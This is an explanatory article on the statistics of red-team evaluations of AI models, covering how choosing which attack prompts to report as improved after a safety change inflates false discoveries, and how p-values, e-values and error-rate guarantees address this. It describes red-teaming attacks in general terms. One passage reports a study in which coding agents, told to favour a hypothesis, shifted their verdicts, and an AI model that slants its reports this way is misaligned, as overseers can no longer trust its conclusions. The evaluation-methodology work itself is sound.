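# Controlling false discoveries when red-teamers choose which prompts to report as improved

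## What it means to report a prompt as improved

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI model to find inputs that make it produce harmful outputs. Most attacks on a language model are prompts, such as a request for help with a poison that is presented as fiction or spread over several messages. People write many of these prompts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public competitions in which participants try to break a model's safeguards, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes how well new models resist attacks from those competitions. Other prompts are written by software. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system in which one model writes an attack, the model under test answers, and a judge scores the answer. A judge labels outputs harmful or safe, and can be a person or, as here, another model. The system uses the stored scores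 to decide what to attack next.

Red-teamers' findings often lead to a safety intervention, which is any change a developer makes to get less harmful outputs, such as further training, a new system prompt (the standing instructions ahead of every conversation), or an added filter. For example, OpenAI shipped a retrained model and stronger surrounding safeguards for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas after its automated red-teaming uncovered a new class of attacks.

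The obvious way for the developer to check whether the change worked is to run attacks before and after it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that every major laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before a release and compares the results with earlier versions or fixed thresholds. According to Kaur, the improvement they most commonly claim is a 50% reduction.

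A recent example is OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which reports how often automated attackers recovered a model's protected reasoning, the intermediate text that it generates on the way to an answer and that OpenAI withholds from users. The attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. A gap that wide is unlikely to be luck unless the number of attacks was tiny. But the model and the safeguards changed together, so the drop can't be attributed to either one alone. The result also doesn't show whether a particular attack stopped working, because it is an average and the evaluation was adaptive, so the two versions may not have faced the same prompts.

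Developers want to make claims about particular attacks. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company often turns a failure it has found into a fixed test and tracks that test across model generations. A list of improved prompts applies this idea to individual prompts, and it is persuasive because each entry can include a harmful transcript from before and a harmless one from after. But the person who draws up the list has usually seen the results. Some of the listed prompts did not improve at all, and choosing prompts by their results increases the share that did not.

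### Harmful rates

A language model normally draws each word of its output (strictly, each token) at random from a probability distribution. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal on one run and usable instructions on the next. What belongs to the prompt is a harmful rate, the probability that it draws a harmful output from a given version of the model:

$$h(x) = P(\text{the judge labels the output harmful} \mid \text{prompt } x).$$

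Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) define the same quantity in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, and their measurements show how little a single run reveals about it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a trick for getting past refusals). With greedy decoding, where the model always takes the likeliest next token, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

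Rates in the middle of the range cause more trouble for a before-and-after comparison, because the verdict can go either way on any run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports results for 876 harmful prompts on a Llama model of the same size, each run under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's output is). The verdict changed at least once for 32% of the prompts. Differences in temperature explain some of those changes, but with the temperature fixed and a different judge, the share of prompts whose verdict changed still ranged from 5.1% to 23.6%.

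Turning off sampling only partly removes the variation between runs. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) used greedy decoding and fixed prompts, yet only 12% to 58% of responses were identical across runs. The server groups requests into batches, and the grouping changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This can reverse a near-tie between two tokens, and the text diverges from there. Verdicts flipped on 1.0% to 4.3% of the test items. At that rate, between two and nine verdicts would change in a set of 200 prompts even if the model had not changed.

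The rate also depends on how one measures it. Kaur points out that changing the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model or sampling protocol will change the number even if the model stays the same. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an example with 50 requests and 100 answers to each. A keyword check, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, found at least one success for every request. Manual inspection found one for only about 42% of requests. A prompt's harmful rate is therefore always its rate under one judge and one set of sampling settings, and comparing rates before and after an intervention means little unless both stay fixed.

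### The null and the false discovery

Write $h_i^{\text{before}}$ and $h_i^{\text{after}}$ for the harmful rates of prompt $i$ on the two versions of the model. The prompt improved if the second is lower than the first. The null hypothesis, or null for short, is the claim that a tester sets out to refute, here that the prompt did not improve:

$$H_i:\quad h_i^{\text{after}} \ge h_i^{\text{before}}.$$

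The null hypothesis $H_i$ is true for prompts that stayed the same or got worse. Nobody observes the two rates directly, so the tester has to work from labelled outputs and ask how surprising they would be if $H_i$ were true. P-values and e-values are two ways to measure that surprise. Strong evidence against the null supports the claim that the prompt improved, but weak evidence doesn't support the claim that nothing changed, because ten runs on each side may be too few to show a real drop. So a prompt missing from a list of improved prompts may well have improved.

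A false discovery is a prompt that someone reports as improved although its null is true. Let $\mathcal{N}$ be the set of prompts whose nulls are true and $R$ the set of prompts in the report. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, carry over to AI models two definitions that go back to the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg in 1995, the false discovery proportion (FDP) and the false discovery rate (FDR):

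$$\text{FDP} = \frac{|\mathcal{N} \cap R|}{\max(|R|,\,1)}, \qquad \text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}[\text{FDP}].$$

The numerator is the number of false discoveries. The denominator is the number of reported prompts, or 1 if there are none, which makes the FDP zero for an empty report. The FDP describes one particular report, and outside a simulation it is unknown because nobody knows which nulls are true. The FDR is the average FDP over hypothetical repetitions of the whole evaluation, each with new outputs, new labels and a new choice of prompts to report. Because the FDR is a property of the procedure, a proof can bound it even when the FDP of a particular report is unknown.

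### A worked example with 200 prompts

Suppose a red team has 200 attack prompts. For 160 of them, the harmful rate stays at 0.5 after the intervention, so their null hypotheses are true. For the other 40, it falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The average harmful rate over all 200 therefore falls modestly, from 0.5 to 0.42. The red team does not know which prompts are which, and it publishes a list of 40 that it believes improved.

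Here are two lists that it might publish.

| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts reported as improved | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, really improved | 36 | 16 |
| False discoveries | 4 | 24 |
| FDP | 10% | 60% |
| Real improvements left off the list | 4 | 24 |
| True average harmful rate of the listed prompts, after the intervention | 0.14 | 0.34 |

Lists A and B look alike if the report prints, for each prompt, a genuine harmful transcript from before and a genuine harmless one from after. But an outsider who runs each list's 40 prompts once against the new version should expect between five and six harmful outputs from List A and between thirteen and fourteen from List B. If the harmful-output rate had really dropped to 0.1 for all 40 prompts in a list, the expected number would be four.

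### What an error guarantee promises

A safety report could attach several different guarantees to a list of prompts reported as improved, and they are easy to confuse because they all use the same small percentages.

"FDR at most 10%" means that $\mathbb{E}[\text{FDP}] \le 0.10$, so over many evaluations run in the same way, false discoveries would make up no more than a tenth of the list on average. Any one list can be much worse. A procedure that produced a list with no false discoveries five times out of six, and a list like List B, with 60% false discoveries, the sixth time, would have an FDR of exactly 10%. Lists that bad cannot occur more often at this level, because a non-negative quantity that averages at most 0.10 can reach 0.60 with probability at most 0.10/0.60, or one in six (Markov's inequality). The guarantee suits a developer who tests many releases and can tolerate an occasional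 bad list. It does not mean that each listed prompt has a 90% chance of having improved, since the evidence will be overwhelming for some prompts and marginal for others.

A reader with only one report to act on would probably rather have a bound on the FDP of that report, with 95% confidence:

$$P(\text{FDP} \le \gamma) \ge 0.95,$$

where $\gamma$ is the stated bound. With $\gamma$ at 10% and 40 prompts on the list, the red team is claiming that at most four are false, and its procedure makes such claims wrongly in at most one evaluation in twenty. When the claim is wrong it can be wrong by a lot. An FDR of 10% does not deliver this. Markov's inequality, applied to an average of 0.10, gives no 95% bound on the FDP below 100%, which is to say no bound at all. In the other direction the implication is decent but not perfect. If the FDP stays within 10% at least 95% of the time, the FDR can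 be no more than 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1, or 14.5%.

The strictest promise is that the list contains no false claim at all, again with 95% confidence. Statisticians call the probability of one or more false discoveries the familywise error rate, and the promise keeps it at or below 5%:

$$P(|\mathcal{N} \cap R| \ge 1) \le 0.05.$$

Under this guarantee a reader may treat any single prompt on the list as improved, such as the one about nerve agents. The guarantee also holds for any part of the list, since part of a list with no false entries has none either. An FDR guarantee does not carry over in this way, because somebody who quotes four prompts from List A could happen to pick the four false ones. However, to avoid even one mistake among 160 true nulls, the red team has to demand more evidence for every prompt, so with the same number of runs it will usually find fewer of the 40 real improvements.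 The criterion is also coarse, because a list with 39 real improvements and one false one counts as a failure, just as List B does.

### Where choice enters

All of these guarantees apply to a procedure, which includes the people or programs that decide what to look at and what to publish. An imagined repetition of the evaluation has to repeat their decisions too. Choosing what to test or report based on results already seen is called adaptive selection, and it can happen at four points.

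- Which prompts to try. A prompt often gets into the set because it once drew a harmful output, as with the fixed tests that OpenAI builds from known failures. The Microsoft system goes further and steers each round towards the categories of risk that have scored worst so far. Zhang and colleagues warn for that reason that their failure counts do not estimate how often failures occur in deployment.
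- When to stop. A tester can go on sampling a prompt until the results from the new version look clean, or a developer can go on adjusting the model until the comparison does. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) to the effect that the company adjusted how the models refuse high-risk requests after it saw regressions in jailbreak resistance. This is sensible engineering. If the final comparison uses the same prompts as the earlier one, though, it is no longer a first look.
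- Which wording to keep. Every rewording is a new prompt with its own harmful rate, and Angell and colleagues found that even non-adversarial rewrites can shift the rate by several orders of magnitude. A tester who tries ten wordings and keeps the one with the largest apparent drop has made ten comparisons and shows one.
- Which results to report. The red team in the example picks 40 prompts out of 200, but it could also pick the judge or the older model to compare with. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains that Google's safety report switches between two earlier Gemini models so that the new one always wins. That is one critic's reading. Gray Swan says that it publishes every result for the releases it tests, which would remove this choice and leave the others.

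False discoveries can be reported without bad faith, and even without a person choosing what to report. Madras and colleagues had language-model agents probe other models and report the behaviour patterns they judged they had found, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The researchers then tried to replicate each claim with 100 new queries. They estimated that the unaided agents' FDR was between 0.4 and 1, depending on the method. List B's 60% falls within that range, although the agents' claims were about patterns in a single model, and a before-and-after comparison of prompts could have a lower or higher FDR.

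## How choosing prompts after seeing results produces false improvements

Choosing which prompts to report after seeing their results can fill a list with false discoveries, even when every transcript is genuine and every label is correct. The mechanisms have long been known in statistics and are simple enough to work out by hand.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose a red team tries 1,000 prompts once each, and every prompt has a harmful rate of 0.1. About 100 draw a harmful output, and the team keeps only those as its test set. The developer then makes a safety intervention that has no effect, and the team reruns the test set. The harmful rates are still 0.1, so about 10 prompts draw a harmful output again and about 90 do not. The team reports that the intervention fixed about 90% of the known attacks. Every claimed fix is a false discovery, so the FDP is 100%.

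The team kept a prompt only if it happened to draw a harmful output on its first run, but did not filter the results of the second run. The result is regression to the mean, in which things selected for an extreme measurement tend to be less extreme when measured again. The 100 prompts would have looked just as fixed if the team had rerun them on the old version. If it had also rerun the 900 prompts it dropped, about 90 of those would have drawn harmful outputs, bringing the total back to about 100.

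Real prompts differ in their harmful rates, and this weakens the effect. A prompt with rate $h$ draws a harmful output on two runs in a row with probability $h^2$. On an unchanged model, the share of kept prompts that come out safe the second time is therefore

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[h^2]}{\mathbb{E}[h]},$$

where the averages run over all the prompts that the team tried. With every rate at 0.1 this gives 90%, and if each prompt either always works or never does, it gives zero. For a case in between, let 900 of the 1,000 prompts have a rate of 0.05 and the other 100 a rate of 0.8. The team keeps about 125 prompts after one run each, and 47% of them look fixed on a rerun of the same model. If it keeps only prompts that succeed twice out of two, it is left with about 66, and 23% of those look fixed on a third run. A stricter entry rule helps because weak prompts rarely pass it, but some regression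 remains.

The prompts that red-teamers want to keep are also the ones most prone to false improvements. *The Instability of Safety* found that in each of four small open models, prompts that drew full compliance more often had less consistent verdicts, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. Requests for copyrighted text were the extreme case, with full compliance 45.9% of the time. For 89% of these prompts, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed on a verdict. These figures may not apply to requests about weapons, because copyright infringement is a mild harm and some of the disagreement came from the judge.

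An automated search can build the same filter into its test set. The system of Zhang and colleagues saves findings that can later serve as regression cases, which check that an old fault has not come back. The system's judge rates how reproducible each failure is, but that rating does not replace running the prompt again.

### Picking the largest apparent drops

A team that runs every prompt on both versions avoids that filter, but it can still go wrong when it chooses which prompts to report after seeing the results. In the running example of 200 prompts, 160 stay at a harmful rate of 0.5 and 40 fall from 0.5 to 0.1. With one run before and one run after, the expected results are as follows.

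| Verdicts before and after | Unchanged prompts (160) | Improved prompts (40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, then safe | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| Safe, then harmful | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Same verdict both times | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If the team reports the 58 prompts in the first row, 40 of its claims are false, an FDP of 69%, which is worse than List B. An unchanged prompt is equally likely to seem better or worse, so the 42 prompts in the second row, which seemed to get worse, give a fair estimate of how many would seem better by luck. A list of improved prompts leaves that row out. So does an overall score, which shows only the net change, here a fall from 100 harmful outputs to 84. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or only on this kind of score, the proportion of outputs with a yes-or-no outcome.

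Running each prompt more times lowers the FDP considerably. Suppose the team runs each prompt ten times on each version and reports those whose count of harmful outputs fell by at least four. An unchanged prompt passes with probability 5.8% and an improved one with probability 61%, so the list has about 34 entries, of which 9 are false, and the FDP is about 27%. But the team may find 34 entries disappointing and lower the threshold to a fall of three. The list then grows to about 53 entries, of which 21 are false, and the FDP goes back up to 40%. Either threshold is reasonable, but choosing it after seeing the list causes the problem.

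Picking the largest drops also exaggerates their size. With one run on each side, the harmful rate of every listed prompt appears to fall from 1 to 0. The true average fall across the 58 is 0.12, because 40 of them did not change and the other 18 fell by 0.4. This exaggeration is called the winner's curse. It affects real improvements too, so removing every false discovery would not correct the sizes of the remaining drops.

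### Repeated tries

A statistical test at the 5% level wrongly declares an improvement at most 5% of the time when the prompt did not improve. Suppose the probability is exactly 5%. If a tester makes ten independent tests of an unchanged prompt, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

With five tests it is 23%, and with twenty it is 64%.

In the example, if each prompt is tested once, about 8 of the 160 unchanged prompts pass. If all 40 real improvements also pass, the FDP is 8 in 48, or 17%. If the team instead gives each prompt ten tries and keeps the best, about 64 unchanged prompts pass, and the FDP is at least 64 in 104, or 62%. The effect is the same whether one person makes all ten tries or ten people make one each and only the successful person writes it up.

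The tries may be rewordings, new random seeds, other judges or other cut-offs for what counts as harmful. They are often not independent, since two judges who read the same outputs will mostly agree. If each of ten tries has a 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success is between 5%, when all ten amount to the same test, and 50%, the sum of the ten chances.

### Why honest analysts do this too

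A red team could read all this and reply, truthfully, that it ran one analysis and reported what it found. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain why the reply is not enough. They write $y$ for the data, $T$ for the test and $\varphi$ for the choices that go into it, such as which cases to exclude and which comparison to focus on. Apart from the textbook case of a single possible test, they distinguish three procedures:

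- $T(y;\varphi)$, where the analyst fixed the choices in advance.
- $T(y;\varphi(y))$, where the analyst runs one test but would have run a different one on different data.
- $T(y;\varphi_{\text{best}}(y))$, where the analyst runs many tests and reports the best. This is "fishing".

When critics raise the problem of multiple comparisons, researchers tend to hear an accusation of fishing. They deny it, and believe this shows they fixed their choices in advance. Gelman and Loken think most of them are in a middle case, where they did not fish but would have chosen different tests if the data had been different. Researchers can do this in good faith and may never notice it, because the tests they would have run on other data leave no trace.

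The middle case can raise the chance of a false success as much as fishing does. Suppose a red team has equal numbers of cyberattack prompts and weapons prompts, looks at the counts, and tests only the category with the larger drop. It has run only one test, but if neither category really changed, its chance of a false success at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^2$, or almost 10%, the same as if it had tested both categories and reported the better one.

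Decisions about labels are even easier to miss. In the main Llama experiment of *The Instability of Safety*, the judge marked 5.9% of responses as full compliance and another 10.9% as partial answers, with limited information and warnings. The harmful rate is therefore 5.9% if partial answers count as safe and 16.8% if they count as harmful. A team that counts them as harmful will probably keep that rule if its results look good. If the results look bad, somebody reads the partial answers, finds them vague, and reasonably concludes that vague answers are safe.

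Having a hypothesis in advance doesn't solve this. Gelman and Loken give the example of the psychologist Bem, who claimed in 2011 that students could sense the future position of erotic pictures on a screen and insisted that he had settled on this hypothesis before the experiment. They had no reason to doubt him, but if the students had done significantly worse than chance on those pictures, that would also have fitted the theory. The hypothesis that an intervention made the model safer is at least as flexible, since "safer" could mean more refusals, vaguer answers, or fewer failures in the category that matters most.

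A p-value gives the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis were true, so it depends on what the analyst would have done with data they never saw. Gelman and Loken use this point to answer the objection that it seems unfair to criticise a study for analyses its researchers would have run on different data. They also say the problem is small when real differences and samples are large and there is little measurement error. If the sample was large, OpenAI's fall from 54.0% to 0.2% would still be convincing even if the analyst could have chosen among many analyses, but a prompt's fall from six harmful outputs in ten to three would not.

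Experiments on language models require an unusual number of choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the prompt, the model, the decoding settings, the retries, the parsing of answers and the metric, and points out that the options multiply. Three defensible options for each of these six choices give 729 versions of the experiment. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) covers studies in which a language model labels the data, as an automated judge does. It distinguishes the risk of reaching a false conclusion by picking a reasonable configuration at random from the feasibility of reaching one on purpose. The risk from random choice applies even to researchers with no preference about the result, because they have to pick some configuration.

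*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) suggests that the bias can also enter at the last step, when someone turns numbers into a verdict. The researchers told coding agents to select, among defensible analyses, the one that best supported a hypothesis. Across 20 runs, the instruction barely changed the distribution of estimated effects, but it reversed one agent's usual conclusion about whether the hypothesis held. That agent quoted a decision rule set beforehand in 2 of 20 conclusions, down from 10 of 20 without the instruction. A second agent's verdicts hardly changed. A list of improved prompts consists of verdicts, so a reader who checks only the underlying rates could miss this kind of selection.

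### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about selection in AI evaluation concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for general quality rather than safety. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies had tested many private variants of a model at once without having to publish every score. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models.

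Their statistical point is the winner's curse again. If a provider tests $N$ variants and publishes the one with the highest estimated score, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k],$$

where $\hat\beta_k$ is the estimated score of variant $k$. The inequality holds even if the variants are identical, provided that the estimates contain some noise. To show this, the researchers submitted the same model to the leaderboard twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model that really did differ scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

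LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had simulated a much larger gain, although their paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box and about 50 points for 20 in the main text. LMArena objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had picked arbitrarily. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation does not separate noise from real differences between variants, which a leaderboard is meant to find.

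That last objection is a good one. LMArena is also right that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, but this doesn't help its case, because picking the best score exploits noise within those intervals. The intervals were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of roughly 11. With independent, normally distributed errors, the best of 27 identical variants would then score a little over 20 points too high on average. That is about twice LMArena's figure but well below the simulated ones, and it would fall with more votes. Meta's actual gain is unknown because Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' final scores. Several of them also disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

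LMArena's strongest defence is its supply of new votes. It promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, if the provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel. By contrast, the numbers for improved prompts in a safety report stay as they were when someone picked the prompts, unless the developer runs the prompts again.

### What audits of AI evaluations have measured

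No published audit appears to have measured the FDP of claims about improved prompts. The audits of 2025 and 2026 mostly count what developers and researchers disclose. Developers' documents are not enough to measure the FDP, because it depends on harmful rates that an auditor would have to estimate with many new runs on both versions. The nearest measurement is by Madras and colleagues, for claims that language-model agents make about other models.

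In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) audited 628 AI papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had run more than once. Between 46% and 67% reported any kind of uncertainty. Anand also estimated the smallest difference that several benchmarks with language-model judges can detect. On the one benchmark with enough published results for an exact comparison, all 17 improvements that Anand recovered from papers were smaller than this minimum. They could still be real, but they are indistinguishable from noise. The papers are not specifically about safety. Anand's own experiment also showed how repeated runs can mislead. The service that passed requests to the judges returned stored copies of earlier responses for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent until Anand noticed.

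Evidence that developers choose flattering results is mixed. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compared the main results tables of four AI vendors. The vendors had filled 20 of 28 possible entries for agent and coding benchmarks, but none of the 28 for benchmarks that test whether a model can use information anywhere in a long input. The tables would look the same whether the vendors had left out bad results or never run the tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has the same limitation. It draws on a community repository of published results and acknowledges that the missing results probably differ systematically from the ones it includes.

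*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether models look more capable on benchmarks that leading laboratories report than on benchmarks they don't. It found no statistically significant evidence that laboratories report results strategically or tune models to the benchmarks they report. But the test compared whole benchmarks, so it could not detect selection among the prompts within one.

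*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports on chemical and biological risk against a reporting standard called STREAM. Reporting practice differed considerably between companies, and some recommended details appeared in none of the reports. Fuller disclosure would make selection easier to spot but would not prevent it. As *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) points out, a paper can get full marks for disclosure even if its experiment was suspect.

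Outsiders could check the claimed improvements directly by rerunning the listed prompts. They already do most of the evaluation after release in at least one area. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counted 248 post-release sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. But *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that offer access to their own models and found that none lets outsiders confirm that the model now answering requests is the one in the published evaluation, although six publish safety comparisons between versions. An outsider who reruns a listed prompt and gets several harmful outputs therefore can't tell whether the claim was false or the company has changed the model since.

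## Measuring the evidence that one prompt improved

Anyone who can still run both versions of a model can test a claimed improvement by running the prompt many times on each. This test produces a p-value or an e-value for that prompt. Every method for controlling errors across a list of prompts uses one such value per prompt, and none can correct a value that is wrong.

### Running the prompt on both versions

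A tester takes one of the 40 prompts in the running example whose harmful rate fell from 0.5 to 0.1, and runs it 20 times on the old version and 20 times on the new one, with the same sampling settings. The same judge labels all 40 outputs and finds 10 harmful outputs from the old version and 2 from the new one, which are the expected counts at those rates.

The tester fixes the number of runs in advance, and the runs must be independent. Twenty stored copies of one response, like those that misled Anand, contain no more information than a single run.

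### Choosing the null

How strong this evidence is depends on the claim that the tester wants to refute.

| Null | In symbols | p-value for 10 of 20 before, 2 of 20 after |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $h^{\text{after}} = h^{\text{before}}$ | 0.014 |
| No improvement | $h^{\text{after}} \ge h^{\text{before}}$ | 0.007 |
| Improvement smaller than 0.2 | $h^{\text{after}} > h^{\text{before}} - 0.2$ | about 0.07 |

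Rejecting "no change" shows only that the rate moved, possibly upwards. It is also too easy, because retraining probably shifts almost every prompt's rate slightly, and enough runs will detect the shift. "No improvement" is the null $H_i$ defined earlier. Rejecting it supports the claim people want to make in a safety report, that the prompt improved, but even a fall from 0.50 to 0.49 counts as an improvement.

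A null hypothesis with a margin addresses this by requiring an improvement of a minimum size. In an example where an agent repeatedly changes a piece of software, *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) counts a change as correct only if it raises a goal metric, such as user engagement, by at least 10% without worsening a guard metric, such as crashes. A red team could likewise require that the rate of harmful outputs for a prompt at least halve, and that the model not refuse more harmless requests. The team must choose the margin before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards could produce more false discoveries. It also needs more runs, since the 40 outputs that were convincing evidence against "no improvement" are inconclusive against a margin of 0.2.

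### A p-value from the counts

Suppose the two versions had the same harmful rate. The 12 harmful outputs would then be equally likely to fall in any 12 of the 40 runs. The p-value is the share of those arrangements that put two or fewer harmful outputs among the new version's 20 runs:

$$p = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{20}{k}\binom{20}{12-k}}{\binom{40}{12}} = \frac{38{,}588{,}810}{5{,}586{,}853{,}480} \approx 0.007.$$

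This is the one-sided Fisher's exact test. Such a favourable result would be even less likely if the prompt had got worse than if it had stayed the same, so the p-value is valid for the whole null hypothesis of no improvement. The p-value is not the probability that the prompt failed to improve.

### An e-value from pairs of runs

To get an e-value, the tester pairs the first run on the old version with the first run on the new one, the second with the second, and so on. Suppose that in nine of the 20 pairs the output went from harmful to safe, in one it went from safe to harmful, and in the other ten the labels agreed. The tester starts from 1, ignores the pairs that agree, multiplies by 1.5 for each "harmful, then safe" pair and multiplies by 0.5 for each reverse pair:

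$$e = 1.5^9 \times 0.5 \approx 19.$$

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, describe this kind of number as a gambler's wealth. Here the gambler starts with one dollar and always stakes half of it on the next disagreement being an improvement. If the prompt did not improve, the bet doesn't make money on average. The average factor for one pair is

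$$1 + 0.5\,P(\text{harmful, safe}) - 0.5\,P(\text{safe, harmful}) = 1 + 0.5\,(h^{\text{before}} - h^{\text{after}}).$$

The two sides are equal because pairs with two harmful outputs count towards both rates and cancel. Under the null, the bracket is zero or negative, so each factor's average is at most 1. The pairs are independent, so the average of the product of the factors is the product of their averages, which is also at most 1.

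By Markov's inequality, an e-value reaches 20 with probability at most 1 in 20 under the null, so an e-value of 19 just misses the 5% level. The sign test gives stronger evidence from the same pairs. If the prompt had not changed, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor the old or new prompt, and nine or more out of ten would favor the new one with probability 11/1024, or about 0.011. The e-value is weaker here, but it lets the tester multiply results from separate batches of runs and, with a bet like this one, stop at any time, which matters for automated searches.

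The tester has to fix the stake before seeing the pair it applies to. With a stake of 0.8 instead of 0.5, nine pairs for improvement and one against would have given an e-value of about 40. Six for and four against would have given 0.05, compared with 0.7 at a stake of 0.5.

Cho and colleagues also use the pairs that agree. The tester guesses both harmful rates in advance, then multiplies by a likelihood ratio for each pair, which is the pair's probability under the guesses divided by its probability if both versions had a rate halfway between them. If the guesses are 0.5 and 0.1, the factor is 2.14 for "harmful, then safe", 0.24 for the reverse, 0.92 for two safe outputs and 0.56 for two harmful ones. With nine safe pairs and one harmful pair among the ten that agree, the e-value is about 59. A bad guess can greatly reduce the e-value. If the true rates were 0.9 and 0.5, the pairs that disagree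 would typically still split nine to one, but those that agree would include nine harmful pairs and one safe pair. The same guesses would then give an e-value of about 1, while the simple bet would still give 19.

### Converting between p-values and e-values

Some procedures for lists need e-values when the tester has only p-values. *E-values* (2019) gives a simple family of conversions:

$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa-1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

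Under the null, a p-value is at worst spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$ over that interval is 1. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the sign test's p-value of 0.011 becomes an e-value of 4.8, much less than the e-value from the direct bet. The tester has to fix $\kappa$ in advance. Choosing the $\kappa$ that gives the largest result for this p-value would give 7.6, but that is not a valid e-value, because the average of this largest result under the null can be infinite.

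Essentially only one conversion turns an e-value into a p-value, $p = \min(1, 1/e)$, which gives 0.052 for an e-value of 19. Converting a p-value to an e-value and back therefore weakens the evidence. A p-value of 0.011, for example, becomes an e-value of 4.8 and then a p-value of 0.21. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) requires a conversion to work for any hypothesis, so the formula applies to both Fisher's test and the sign test.

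The conversion also works for the mid-p value, a common variant of the p-value. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the mid-p version of the sign test, under the name McNemar's test, for small yes-or-no comparisons. The mid-p value counts only half the probability of the observed result, which lowers 0.011 to 0.006. It can fall below 0.05 slightly more than 5% of the time under the null, so strictly it is not a p-value. The conversion still gives a valid e-value because its curve is convex, the property that *Testing with p*-values* (2020) uses to extend such conversions beyond ordinary p-values.

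### How many runs it takes

With more runs, the tester can expect to find smaller improvements. The table gives the smallest drop from a harmful rate of 0.5 that Fisher's one-sided test detects at the 5% level in four out of five evaluations. The last three rows are approximations.

| Runs on each version | Smallest fall detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.26 |
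| 100 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.13 |

The test detects a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 about 84% of the time with 20 runs on each side, but only 47% of the time with 10. Halving the smallest detectable fall takes roughly four times as many runs.

Improvement is harder to show for prompts that rarely produced harmful outputs before the intervention. With 20 runs on each version, a result of zero harmful outputs on the new version is significant only if the old version produced at least five. A prompt with a harmful rate of 0.05 will almost never produce that many in 20 runs. To show that an intervention reduced such a rate to zero, the tester needs about 130 runs on each version.

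*The Instability of Safety* recommends far fewer runs, at least three per prompt and ten for important decisions. Those numbers are meant for finding a prompt's most common verdict on one model, and they are too small for comparing two rates.

### Comparing like with like

A valid p-value or e-value shows that the judge's labels differ between two sets of runs, but not that the intervention caused the difference. An attack success rate is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that these rates support a claim that one system is safer than another if the quantities they estimate are comparable, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and the rates measure those quantities accurately.

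Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers sampled 392 responses to each request for the better attack, but only one for the other, and in effect counted a success if any response was harmful. A prompt with a harmful rate of just 0.01 produces at least one harmful output in 392 samples 98% of the time. The same mistake can affect a before-and-after comparison if the red team makes ten attempts per prompt while searching for attacks and only one afterwards. The measured success rate for a prompt whose harmful rate stays at 0.1 would then appear to fall from 65% to 10%.

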